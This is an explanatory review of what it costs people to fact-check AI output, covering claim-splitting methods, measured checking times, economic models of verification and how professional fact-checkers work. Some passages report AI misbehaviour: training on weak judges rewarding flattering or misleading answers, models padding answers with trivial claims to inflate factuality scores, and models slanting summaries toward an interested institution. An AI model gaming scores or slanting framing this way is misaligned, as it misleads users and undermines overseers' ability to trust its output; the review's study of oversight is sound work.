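# The Cost of Human Verification in the Oversight of AI Factual Claims

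## Why the cost of checking limits human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to watch, judge and correct what AI systems produce. Much of this work is checking facts. Some of what chatbots and research agents assert is false, and the false claims tend to read just like the true ones. To tell them apart, a person has to look things up, which takes time, some skill and access to evidence. Researchers have timed and scored people doing this, and the results imply an upper limit on how much AI output people can check.

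In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) give a typical example of the material they asked people to check. A user asks why some lakes are green, and the AI system replies that algal blooms come mostly from an excess of nutrients, especially phosphorus and nitrogen, and that these elements fertilize the algae. Any school biology text will confirm that the elements fertilize algae, once the checker has looked back to see which elements "these" are. Checking that blooms come "mostly" from excess nutrients takes more work, because a page confirming that phosphorus feeds algae is not enough. The checker needs a source that compares nutrients with warmth, sunlight and still water, and then has to decide whether to trust it.

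Numbers don't always settle a claim either. Another example from the same study is whether strawberries supply a significant part of a person's daily vitamin C. Adults need 40 mg a day, according to one source, and a US government food table lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of raw strawberries, which is more than the daily need. But an article on berries in the same search results gives a range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries, and at the bottom of that range a 100 g serving supplies an eighth of the daily need.

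A claim is a statement, like these, that evidence could show to be true or false. A verdict is the checker's decision on a claim, such as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. In a source check, the person opens the page that the answer cites and decides whether it supports the claim. In a full check, the person decides whether the claim is true given all the evidence anyone can find. An answer that cited only the food table and the 40 mg guideline would pass a source check on strawberries, but a full check would take more thought. Nobody can do a full check of every claim, so people mostly do spot checks, in which they check only a sample.

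### Three reasons to check

How fast the cost grows depends on why someone is checking. One reason is to measure how accurate a system is. In June and July 2025, a period given in the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU (2025), the union of European public broadcasters, coordinated the work and the BBC led it. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported the headline result: the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time. (The journalists also marked answers down for poor sourcing and missing context, so this is not a rate of false claims.)

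A random sample of 3,000 answers is enough to estimate a rate to within about two percentage points, whether the system gave a million answers or a billion. So although 3,000 answers are a lot for journalists to read, it hardly matters for measurement that they are a tiny share of what four popular assistants write in a summer. The amount of checking depends on the precision wanted, and the work must be repeated for each new model and for each topic or language for which someone wants a separate figure.

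Catching errors before anyone acts on them takes far more work than checking a sample, because a sample doesn't protect readers whose answers fall outside it. To protect every reader, someone has to check every answer, so the work grows in proportion to the output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, likewise concludes that review effort is proportional to the size of the task when no automatic test of correctness exists, even for a routine report.

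*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker's cost of delegating a task to AI as the cost of using the AI, plus the cost of checking its output, plus the cost of redoing the task whenever the check catches an error. Suppose a summary takes an hour to write by hand, the AI gets it right nine times in ten, and a careful check catches four errors in five. Redoing then takes 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average. If using the AI takes almost no time, delegation saves time as long as the check takes less than about 55 minutes. Skipping the check saves the full hour but passes on every error. In the model, small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked.

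People also check claims to produce labels, which are verdicts that developers use to train or grade a model. The amount of work depends on the number of examples, which the developer can choose, but each example needs more care because later users will treat its label as the truth. To produce reference labels (the verdicts treated as correct when checkers are scored) for 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, Jain and colleagues had three raters with special training in fact-checking judge each sentence, and took the majority verdict. A developer can reuse these labels to grade any number of checkers, but they are much less useful for judging a newer model, which makes different mistakes in different sentences.

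### The basic formula

For all three purposes the human time comes from the same multiplication:

hours = claims checked × minutes per check × checkers per claim ÷ 60

Data from Jain and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long checking takes, if each sentence is treated as one claim. In one experiment, 475 people recruited online, with no particular background in fact-checking, each rated 42 sentences at a pace of 25.2 an hour, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence. The 1,918 sentences received an average of 10.4 ratings each, or nearly 20,000 in total. At that pace, the ratings would take roughly 800 hours, or twenty weeks for one person working full time.

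The number of claims depends on the purpose, how much the system writes and how finely the checker divides the text. OpenAI counted claims in real ChatGPT answers from two GPT-5 models and two earlier models, all since superseded. The answers averaged six to eight correct claims each, and 4.5% to 12.9% of all claims were incorrect. At 2.4 minutes per claim, checking seven claims takes about 17 minutes, for an answer that takes perhaps a minute to read.

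Minutes per check is the least stable of the three terms, varying with the claim, the choice between a source check and a full check, and the checker's skill, patience and access to paywalled or specialist material. In later rounds of the DeepMind research, raters checked only 13 to 15 sentences an hour, spending more than four minutes on each. Some of those rounds were restricted to harder sentences, and many gave raters AI-gathered material on the screen. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery through AI, allows for checking effort that grows faster than the length of the thing checked, which seems right for a long report whose conclusions depend on one another.

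How many checkers each claim needs depends on how often they disagree and how serious a wrong verdict would be. In the 800-hour experiment, individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote raised this by 5.5 percentage points, to 80.6%, but required an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, not counting the surplus ratings the researchers discarded.

The formula gives a floor. It leaves out recruiting and training the checkers, settling their disagreements, and fixing whatever they find.

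### Why writing got cheap and checking did not

Until recently, producing a plausible scientific paper took expertise, data and months of work. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this effort served as a rough filter, and that peer review and the other filters of science implicitly relied on it. AI removes the need for that effort. A language model can produce a false sentence as easily as a true one, but a person checking the sentence has to find something outside the text to compare it with. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write.

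Ma adds two points that apply well beyond science. First, a writer works out the structure of an argument once (or, with AI, perhaps never), but every reader who wants to rely on it has to identify the claims, the evidence and the unstated assumptions again. Second, improvements help generation more than checking, because a better generator lets one person produce many more documents at once, while a better checking method still handles them one at a time.

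Checking AI-written text costs much more than producing it, even when a machine does the checking. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models wrote false or misleading news articles, and an AI agent with web search fact-checked them. An article cost 1.45 US cents to write on average and 17.86 cents to check, about twelve times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is expensive to run, to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which is very cheap. Web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the checking cost, so a cheaper search service would narrow the gap, but the language model's share of the checking still cost more than four times as much as the writing. Human checking is even more expensive. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, one 2.4-minute check costs 60 cents, about forty times the average cost of writing an entire article.

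Once checking makes up most of the cost of an article, making the writing cheaper saves little. The number of articles a fixed budget can cover is the budget divided by the combined cost of writing and checking one article. At the average costs Huang and colleagues report, making the writing free would raise that number by only 8%. *NOVA* concludes more generally that when verification costs far more than generation, the capacity to verify determines the pace of discovery.

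Mathematicians face the same problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that verification is now the step that takes the most work, and describes how false lemmas accumulate inside an AI system whose checker is too lenient. But mathematicians can at least translate a proof into a form that a computer can verify. Ma notes that the rest of science has no equivalent of formal proof. Ordinary factual claims, such as a claim about lakes, have no equivalent either.

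### The model in "Some Simple Economics of AGI"

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this asymmetry. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They assign every task two costs. The cost to automate is the task's intrinsic difficulty divided by the product of available compute and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is

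$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $t_{fb}$ is the time before the truth about the output comes to light, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A compiler exposes a coding error in milliseconds; a bad venture investment can take years to show itself, and the checker carries the responsibility all that while. Experience brings the cost down, except that experienced people charge more. If wages rise with experience to the power 1.5, say, an expert with four times the experience costs twice as much per verified task.

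Firms give a task to AI when automating it costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than some budget. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks. AI can do eight of them cheaply, people can affordably verify five, and four are in both groups. The verifiable share, the portion of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, is 40%. The measurability gap, as Catalini and colleagues call the difference between the share AI can do cheaply and the share people can affordably verify, is 80% minus 50%, or 30%. They attribute the danger to the share of tasks that AI does cheaply and nobody can afford to verify, which here is 80% minus 40%, or 40%. As compute grows, AI can do all ten tasks, but the verifiable share can never exceed the five that people can afford to verify, so the rest go unchecked.

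The model's conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that total human time is fixed and that people gain experience by doing the work, so the supply of future checkers shrinks when AI takes over junior jobs. The core version also takes wages and verification budgets as given and classifies each task as either verifiable or not, although the economists expect firms to fall back on sampling in practice. The model also fits fact-checking only loosely. People have already measured the vitamin C content of strawberries, so a checker spends time searching and reading rather than waiting five years for the answer. The model is better for describing the direction of change than for calculating how many hours checking will take.

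The paper counts better monitoring tools and training among the things that lower the cost to verify. The press release, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), puts the limit more strongly, describing the time a person needs to check AI's work as fixed by biology. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how firms buy and combine AI services, also suggests that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should become easier as the tools improve.

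### Can AI do the checking?

The main objection to the model is that AI can both generate and verify, so the cost of verification also falls. Two studies support this objection. Jain and colleagues' AI rater, which searches the web and gives verdicts, matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority vote. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an AI verifier for computer tasks that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

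Catalini and colleagues accept that AI verification will become very cheap, but argue that it creates false confidence, because an AI checker trained on the same data as the AI writer will tend to make the same errors. Their model includes a large penalty on AI-checked work to reflect this, but they assume the size of the penalty rather than measure it. *VeriHarness* (2026) shows that such shared errors do occur. It examined an AI checker that compared ten attempts at the same task by one model, and found claims on which all ten attempts were wrong and the checker accepted their common answer.

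The strong form of the theory, in which human verification limits everything, fails despite this reply, because an imperfect AI rater that beats the available people is worth using. The reply does change where people spend their time. Anyone who relies on an AI rater needs to know how often it is wrong, and the 87.7% figure exists only because trained people had first labelled all 1,918 sentences. AI can take over much of the work of catching errors, which grows with output, and leave people with measurement and labelling, which grow far more slowly. The quality of the human labels limits how well this arrangement works.

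Poor labels do particular harm in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable judges end up rewarding answers that merely look good, including misleading and flattering ones. Suppose judges with two minutes per answer approve 80% of the true answers and 80% of the false but plausible ones. The model then scores no better for being right than for being plausibly wrong, but a confident tone, neat detail and agreement with the judge's opinions may still raise its score, so training favours those. Collecting more labels won't fix this, because averaging over many judges cancels their independent errors but not the mistakes that most of them share. If the developers then grade the finished model using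 the same kind of judge, its score will go up even if its answers are no more accurate.

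## Dividing an AI answer into claims that can be checked

The number of checks an answer needs depends on what counts as one claim. OpenAI found six to eight correct claims in an average ChatGPT answer, while several research groups find twenty to forty claims in a single paragraph. They examined different answers and also divided them into claims of different sizes.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out four steps for a language model to split a sentence into claims, which a person can also follow. The checker first keeps only what evidence could verify, then rewrites it to make sense without any other context. Next, the checker works out how the parts of the sentence relate, and finally splits it. The checker stops at the first step if the result is "No verifiable claim", or at the second if it is "Cannot be decontextualized".

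*CREDENCE* (2026) gives four requirements for the list of claims drawn from a sentence. Each claim must make at most one checkable assertion, the list must cover the whole sentence, everything the sentence names must appear somewhere in the list, and no two claims can be near-paraphrases of each other. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) adds that a claim must be specific enough to check.

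### One paragraph, four ways of counting

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, asked GPT-4o which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The model answered that he was a prominent leader and medicine man from the Bedonkohe band of the Chiricahua Apache. It added that people often call him a chief although he did not inherit the position, and that he was a respected warrior and spiritual figure, crucial to the resistance against US and Mexican campaigns in the late nineteenth century. It ended by saying that he became a symbol of Native American defiance.

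"Prominent", "respected" and "crucial" can go, because no evidence would settle them. The sentence about a symbol is borderline, but histories either describe him that way or they don't, so it stays. With "Geronimo" in place of every "he", the paragraph divides into ten atomic claims (claims reduced to a single fact, so that each gets a single verdict):

1. Geronimo was an Apache leader.
2. Geronimo was a medicine man.
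3. Geronimo belonged to the Bedonkohe band.
4. The Bedonkohe were a band of the Chiricahua Apache.
5. People often call Geronimo a chief.
6. Geronimo was not a hereditary chief.
7. Geronimo was a warrior.
8. Geronimo resisted US campaigns in the late nineteenth century.
9. Geronimo resisted Mexican campaigns in the late nineteenth century.
10. Geronimo became a symbol of Native American defiance.

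"Spiritual figure" repeats "medicine man", so it isn't listed as a separate claim. A stricter checker could separate the dates from the campaigns and count twelve claims.

Wanner and colleagues also made a false version of the answer, in which the opening words call Geronimo a leader of the Sioux. How much this one error lowers the score depends on the unit:

| Unit | Checks | Units still true in the false version |
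|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Sentence | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Event or state, with its details | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Atomic claim | 10 | 9 of 10 |

Dividing an answer into atomic claims lets the checker see exactly where an error is. But if the answer is scored by the percentage of its claims that are correct, it can score 90% and still get the user's question wrong.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced atomic scoring of AI answers in *FActScore*. They scored individual facts rather than whole sentences because a sentence can mix truth and error. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. A model's FActScore is the percentage of atomic facts in an answer that a chosen source supports, averaged over the model's answers.

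The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into facts, and freelancers corrected the splits. Other freelancers then labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Both systems are long out of date. Where two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

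The human work cost $4 per biography. At the freelancers' rate of $15 to $25 an hour, that pays for 10 to 16 minutes to check an average of 34 facts, or 17 to 28 seconds per fact. The biographies averaged eight sentences, so the freelancers spent 1.2 to 2 minutes per sentence, compared with 2.4 minutes for the raters whom Jain and colleagues timed. Presumably, one reading of a Wikipedia page was enough to check several facts. Dividing an answer more finely therefore increases the number of checks much more than the total time, and the basic formula is only accurate if the count and the minutes refer to the same unit. Multiplying 34 facts by the 2.4 minutes measured per sentence would give 82 minutes, at least five times what the freelancers needed.

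Even so, Min and colleagues calculated that paying people to score 6,500 biographies would have cost $26,000, so they built an automatic scorer. Its estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but much of the later work deals with texts that don't.

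### Keeping only verifiable claims

Outside biographies, much AI text makes no claim that evidence could settle. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE, a successor that uses Google Search, extracted everything anyway, including an answer's comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with any necessary details of time, place or identity. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with the names of what they refer to. Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments.

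The number of verifiable claims per sentence varies widely with the type of text. Song and colleagues counted 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books, 1.71 in simple explanations, 0.92 in everyday chatbot conversations and 0.03 in stories, or about one in an average story response of 34 sentences. They counted 2.08 in biographies. FActScore, which divides text more finely, counted more than twice as many per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies.

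A claim that is verifiable in principle can still be hard to settle. When people judged 320 extracted claims against up to ten Google results each, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted, and could not decide the remaining 42%. Some of the undecided claims were too vague, such as one that mentioned a 2019 systematic review in a named journal without saying which review. For others, the search results confirmed the parts of the claim but not the connection between them.

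VeriScore also corrects for answers that score well by saying little. Its score is the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of claims that are supported and the number of supported claims divided by a target (capped at 1). If the target is 20 and nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, the two figures are 0.9 and 0.45, and the score is 0.6. Researchers still use the method. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

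### Lost context and compound claims

The most common fault when dividing an answer into claims is producing a claim that doesn't make sense by itself. For example, FActScore's method produced "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify the person. Newer extractors do this less. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misreported the answer, and 13 couldn't be understood without the surrounding text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduced an extractor, Claimify, that also flags sentences with several plausible readings when the context doesn't make clear which one the writer meant. The original answers implied 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

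Missing details do more harm than missing names, because the checker may not notice them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. One existing method splits this sentence into three claims, one of which is only that France has 64.5 million people. A checker who finds a total that includes the overseas departments will mark that claim false. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, but then if the year is wrong, the entire claim is marked false even though the population is correct.

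TriQua attaches the year and the exclusion to the central fact as labelled details. The checker sees all three parts together and can give a separate verdict on each after one lookup. In a test on 157 ChatGPT biographies, using the researchers' main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, and the human scores counted atomic facts, which favours a method that counts small units.

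Some claims cannot be split. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Anyone can confirm that Johnson was impeached, but the statement is about the precedent, and a checker who splits it into facts that are easy to check loses that claim.

These choices change the results even when the text stays the same. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods of dividing the same set of biographies and got different numbers of claims and different FActScores. A reported accuracy of 80% therefore means little unless the reader knows how the text was divided. The paper recommends deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, which at least keeps the division from adding errors that weren't in the text.

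### Trivial facts and vital ones

Splitting too finely fills the list with facts nobody needs to check. SAFE took one sentence about Longwood House and extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A model can exploit this by adding obvious or repeated claims to its answer. Suppose five of an answer's ten substantive claims are correct. If the answer also correctly says in ten different ways that its subject is a footballer, its score rises from 50% to 75%. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score above 80% while conveying no substantial knowledge.

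Their remedy filters the list before anyone checks it. It gives each claim a weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where $H$ is a set of near-certain facts about any subject of that kind, such as that the person exists. A claim that follows from these facts has a probability close to 1 and a weight close to 0. A claim with a probability of 5% gets a weight of about 3. The program then selects the claims with the highest total weight, on condition that no selected claim implies another. For a human checker the same filter would save time as well as protect the score.

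Weighting all claims equally also hides serious errors. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then falsify or delete the most important piece of information. For questions with a single right answer, the paragraphs averaged 22.4 claims, only 4.3 of them vital to the question. Falsifying the key fact lowered the average FActScore from 82.6% to 76.6%, and deleting it had practically no effect. Another test, which fails an answer if any vital claim lacks support, caught 90% of the falsified answers but also failed 45% of the unaltered ones. It therefore makes sense to check vital claims first, but not to reject an answer automatically when one lacks support.

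### True claims, false impression

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it passes a check. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, produced such texts by changing the order of events. In their example, Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the text puts the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have caused the violence, although every event happened. They reordered 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and tested whether automatic methods scored the true summary higher than the reordered one. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4o mini, the small model FActScore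 used in this test, reached 64.2% when it judged the text as a whole, the best result of any existing method tested. Current models may well do better at judging whole texts, but a stronger model would improve FActScore's results little, because dividing the text discards most of the information about order.

A model can do this without being asked to deceive. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations six stipulated facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a summary. They then asked again on behalf of an institution with an interest in the outcome, such as a university that wants more students. Across 160 scenarios, the models included almost the same facts both times. But when asked on the institution's behalf, every configuration put favourable facts earlier and used more favourable language, for instance changing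 a maximum cost of $8,900 to "just $8,900".

Checking more claims won't reveal any of this. A reviewer must separately judge the whole answer, and must have seen enough of the evidence to know what impression it should give.

### How many claims a long report contains

A deep research report, which an AI agent writes with citations after searching many sources, is much longer than a chatbot answer. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people divide the full text of two such reports into claims. They found 728 claims, an average of 364 per report and 7.2 per paragraph. The average paragraph held about as many claims as OpenAI counted in an entire ChatGPT answer.

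| Text | Average number of claims | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answer in real use | 6 to 8 correct ones | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o paragraph, question with one right answer | 22.4 | Wanner and colleagues |
| GPT-4o paragraph, open-ended question | 29.0 | Wanner and colleagues |
| ChatGPT biography of about 155 words | 34.7 | Min and colleagues |
| Deep research report | 364 | Han and colleagues |

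At the FActScore freelancers' pace, 364 claims would take about two to three hours. At 2.4 minutes each they would take nearly fifteen. The slower pace is probably nearer the truth for claims that draw on many different pages, though not every one of the 364 needs checking. DEER sorts them by whether they need outside evidence and where that evidence is:

| Type | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
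| A | Cited in the sentence itself | A solar cell's efficiency, with a citation |
| B | Cited elsewhere in the same section or paragraph | The cell's layers explain its efficiency |
| C | Cited in an earlier section or paragraph | The findings confirm earlier studies |
| D | None needed, because the sentence recaps the report | The report has reviewed recent advances |
| E | None needed, as with common knowledge or the author's own results | Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy |
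| F | Needed, but the report gives no source | The panels last 50 years without degrading |

Types B and C make up 37.5% of the claims that have a source somewhere in the report. A checker who follows only the citation markers would miss all of them. DEER uses a language model to trace each one back to the sentence that carries its citation. The researchers estimate that this raises the share of sourced claims that can be checked from 62.5% to about 91%.

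DEER verifies only types A to C, which makes sense for a source check. A full check must also include type F, because an uncited claim about 50-year panels is as likely to mislead a buyer as a cited one. For type F claims, the checker has to find the evidence from scratch.

Dividing a report into claims by hand is slow, so DEER normally uses a language model for that too. Han and colleagues chose a cheap model, GPT-5-mini, which found 91% of the claims that people had found. GPT-5.2 found 96% in its most thorough setting, at about sixteen times the cost. With GPT-5-mini, about 34 claims per report never reach a checker.

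## How trained fact-checkers check a claim, and how long it takes

Once an AI answer has been split into claims, someone has to reach a verdict on each one. Professional fact-checkers have the most practice at this, although they mostly check politicians and viral posts. Three interview studies describe how they work. *True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022) covers 21 fact-checkers in 19 countries, and *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (Juneja and Mitra, 2022) covers 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2023) covers eight people from Full Fact, an independent British fact-checking organisation, and from a large UK news organisation. Procter and colleagues had planned to observe the teams at work, but the pandemic prevented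 it. All three studies rely on fact-checkers' own accounts of their work.

### One claim at a fact-checking desk

A fact-checker in Kazakhstan told Micallef and colleagues how he handled a claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked the Hong Kong police the sixth most reliable in the world in 2019.

Fact-checkers first have to decide whether to check a claim like this. A fact-checker in Argentina described getting 300 or more reader requests a day, which is more than people can read. At Full Fact, the team meets each morning to discuss how widely a claim has spread, who made it and how much harm it could do. An editor at the news organisation also considers whether a correction would bring the claim to people who would otherwise never have heard it.

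To check a claim that the Hong Kong police ranked sixth in the world, the fact-checker in Kazakhstan first asked whether the think tank cited for it existed, and whether it was really a think tank or just a firm registered in Canada. He also considered that someone on Twitter might have made the whole thing up. If there was a study, he would read it to see how many countries it covered and what criteria it used. A ranking of thirty countries, for instance, wouldn't support "sixth in the world", even if the Hong Kong police came sixth in it.

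Fact-checkers sometimes have to settle what a claim means before they look for evidence. One of the British fact-checkers described a magazine article in which a well-known author wrote that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. This was true if she meant that some vaccinated people still catch the virus and pass it on, but false if she meant that vaccination makes no difference to the spread. The fact-checker concluded from the rest of the article that she meant the second, and said the team had many detailed conversations of this kind.

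Of the two British teams, Full Fact usually starts with documents and calls an expert when the claim is broad or the topic unfamiliar. The news organisation nearly always calls an expert, and preferably several, because it wants to attribute the judgment to someone outside the organisation. Finding the right person can take a long time, because the fact-checker has to look into the expert's qualifications, earlier statements and possible stake in the matter. Names can mislead. One group that sounded as if it supported action on climate change was a coalition of coal producers. A previous fact-check on the same subject saves much of this work because it already links to the relevant documents, so checking twenty claims on one topic should take much less time than checking twenty on different topics.

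Most of the fact-checkers Micallef and colleagues interviewed also ask whoever made the claim to respond, which can delay the work for days. A fact-checker in the UK said that government press offices can take days to explain what their own statistics mean.

A colleague then reviews the result. At Full Fact, the reviewer does almost as much work as the writer, because the reviewer rebuilds the evidence from scratch. At least three people work on every piece, and a complicated one can involve eight or ten. In the basic formula, a published Full Fact verdict therefore includes roughly two full checks and part of a third.

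The fact-checker in Kazakhstan allowed only half an hour to write the article and another half hour to edit and publish it. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) treats writing as a separate task. The researchers worked with several fact-checking organisations and built a system of AI agents to draft and revise the articles, but they report that professionals generally don't trust AI to write them alone.

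### What an AI audit could omit

Juneja and Mitra identify six roles in fact-checking: editors, external fact-checkers, in-house fact-checkers, investigators, social media managers and advocates for better public data. Someone auditing AI answers has most in common with the in-house fact-checker, who corrects a publication's own stories. *Time* magazine set up a department to check every word before it was printed. External fact-checkers instead choose a few of the claims other people have already made in public.

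Much of a fact-checking desk's work comes from that public role, and an AI audit can skip that work. An auditor who draws claims at random doesn't need a morning meeting to decide which ones matter. The auditor has no politician to ask for comment, and asking the AI system what it meant only produces more text to check. The auditor also doesn't have to write a neutral article, avoid spreading the claim further or find readers for the correction, and only needs to record a verdict, a link to the evidence and a sentence of explanation.

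Checkers of AI claims still have to interpret each claim, because an AI system can write an ambiguous sentence as easily as a columnist can. They also have to search for evidence and, for some claims, call an expert. The hardest decision is whether to keep the independent review, since it nearly doubles the work. An auditor who only wants a rough error rate can reasonably review a sample of the verdicts, but it would be a mistake to save money this way on reference labels. Reviewing only the claims that the first checker marked false would miss any false claim that the first checker accepted.

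### The figure of 15 minutes to one day

Papers on automated fact-checking often state how long a professional takes to check one claim. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 15 minutes to one day, citing "Hassan et al., 2015". The same citation also appears elsewhere for a range of less than an hour to a few days.

Hassan published more than one paper in 2015. *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (Hassan, Li and Tremayne, 2015) describes software that picks out the sentences worth checking, but gives no time per claim. The more likely source of the estimate is *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking*, which Hassan and Bill Adair of Duke University presented at a journalism symposium that autumn, as Poynter (2015) reported. In *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017) cited their earlier work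 for the upper figure and stated it more precisely, as about one day to research and write a typical article about a claim.

The day therefore includes the writing, and they offer the estimate as a general fact about the trade rather than a measurement. It is unclear where the 15 minutes came from. Other estimates from the same circle of researchers don't match the range well. Adair and Yang (2014), in *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers*, wrote that each claim needs hours of research, while slides from the University of Texas at Arlington (2016), where the software was developed, give a time of up to days. The range "15 minutes to one day" is fine as a rough statement that the time varies enormously, but it shouldn't go into a calculation as though it had been measured.

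Micallef and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers in 2020 and 2021, so their figures are somewhat newer. Some fact-checkers checked a couple of claims a day, and others spent a few days on each. One in Kyrgyzstan said that most claims take two to three days, the easiest take about an hour, and a very difficult one takes a month or more. These figures are also recollections, and they mix working time with waiting time. A claim that takes three days because a ministry is slow to reply may need only three hours of work. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and fact-checkers who now use AI to search and summarise may well be faster.

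A fact-checker who finishes two claims in an eight-hour day spends roughly four hours on each, or three without the hour for writing, editing and publishing. Three hours is 75 times the 2.4 minutes that the online raters in the study by Jain and colleagues spent on a sentence.

Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of claims. Fact-checkers look for statements that people dispute, and they have to defend their verdicts in public. They would not spend a morning checking an undisputed claim, such as that phosphorus fertilizes algae. Three hours is a reasonable guess for the few claims in an AI answer that are as difficult as the ones professionals choose, but applying it to every claim would greatly overstate the time needed.

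### Wineburg and McGrew's experiment

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) timed 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students as they used live websites and said what they were thinking. Participants could search the web as they normally would. The paper covers three of the six tasks.

In one task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles about bullying. One was published by the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American paediatricians, which has 64,000 members. The other was published by the American College of Pediatricians, which has an equally official-looking website but is a group of a few hundred that broke away from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples.

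In another task, they had five minutes to judge minimumwage.com, which carried an article arguing that higher wages in the US would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which presents itself as a nonpartisan research organisation. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. Anyone who hadn't found the institute after five minutes got three more minutes and a hint that someone else was paying for the site.

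In the last task, participants again had five minutes, this time to find out who had paid more than a million dollars in legal costs for nine school students who sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score on the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
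| Score on minimumwage.com, before the hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Time to find the firm, for those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Score on the lawsuit (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Half the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College.

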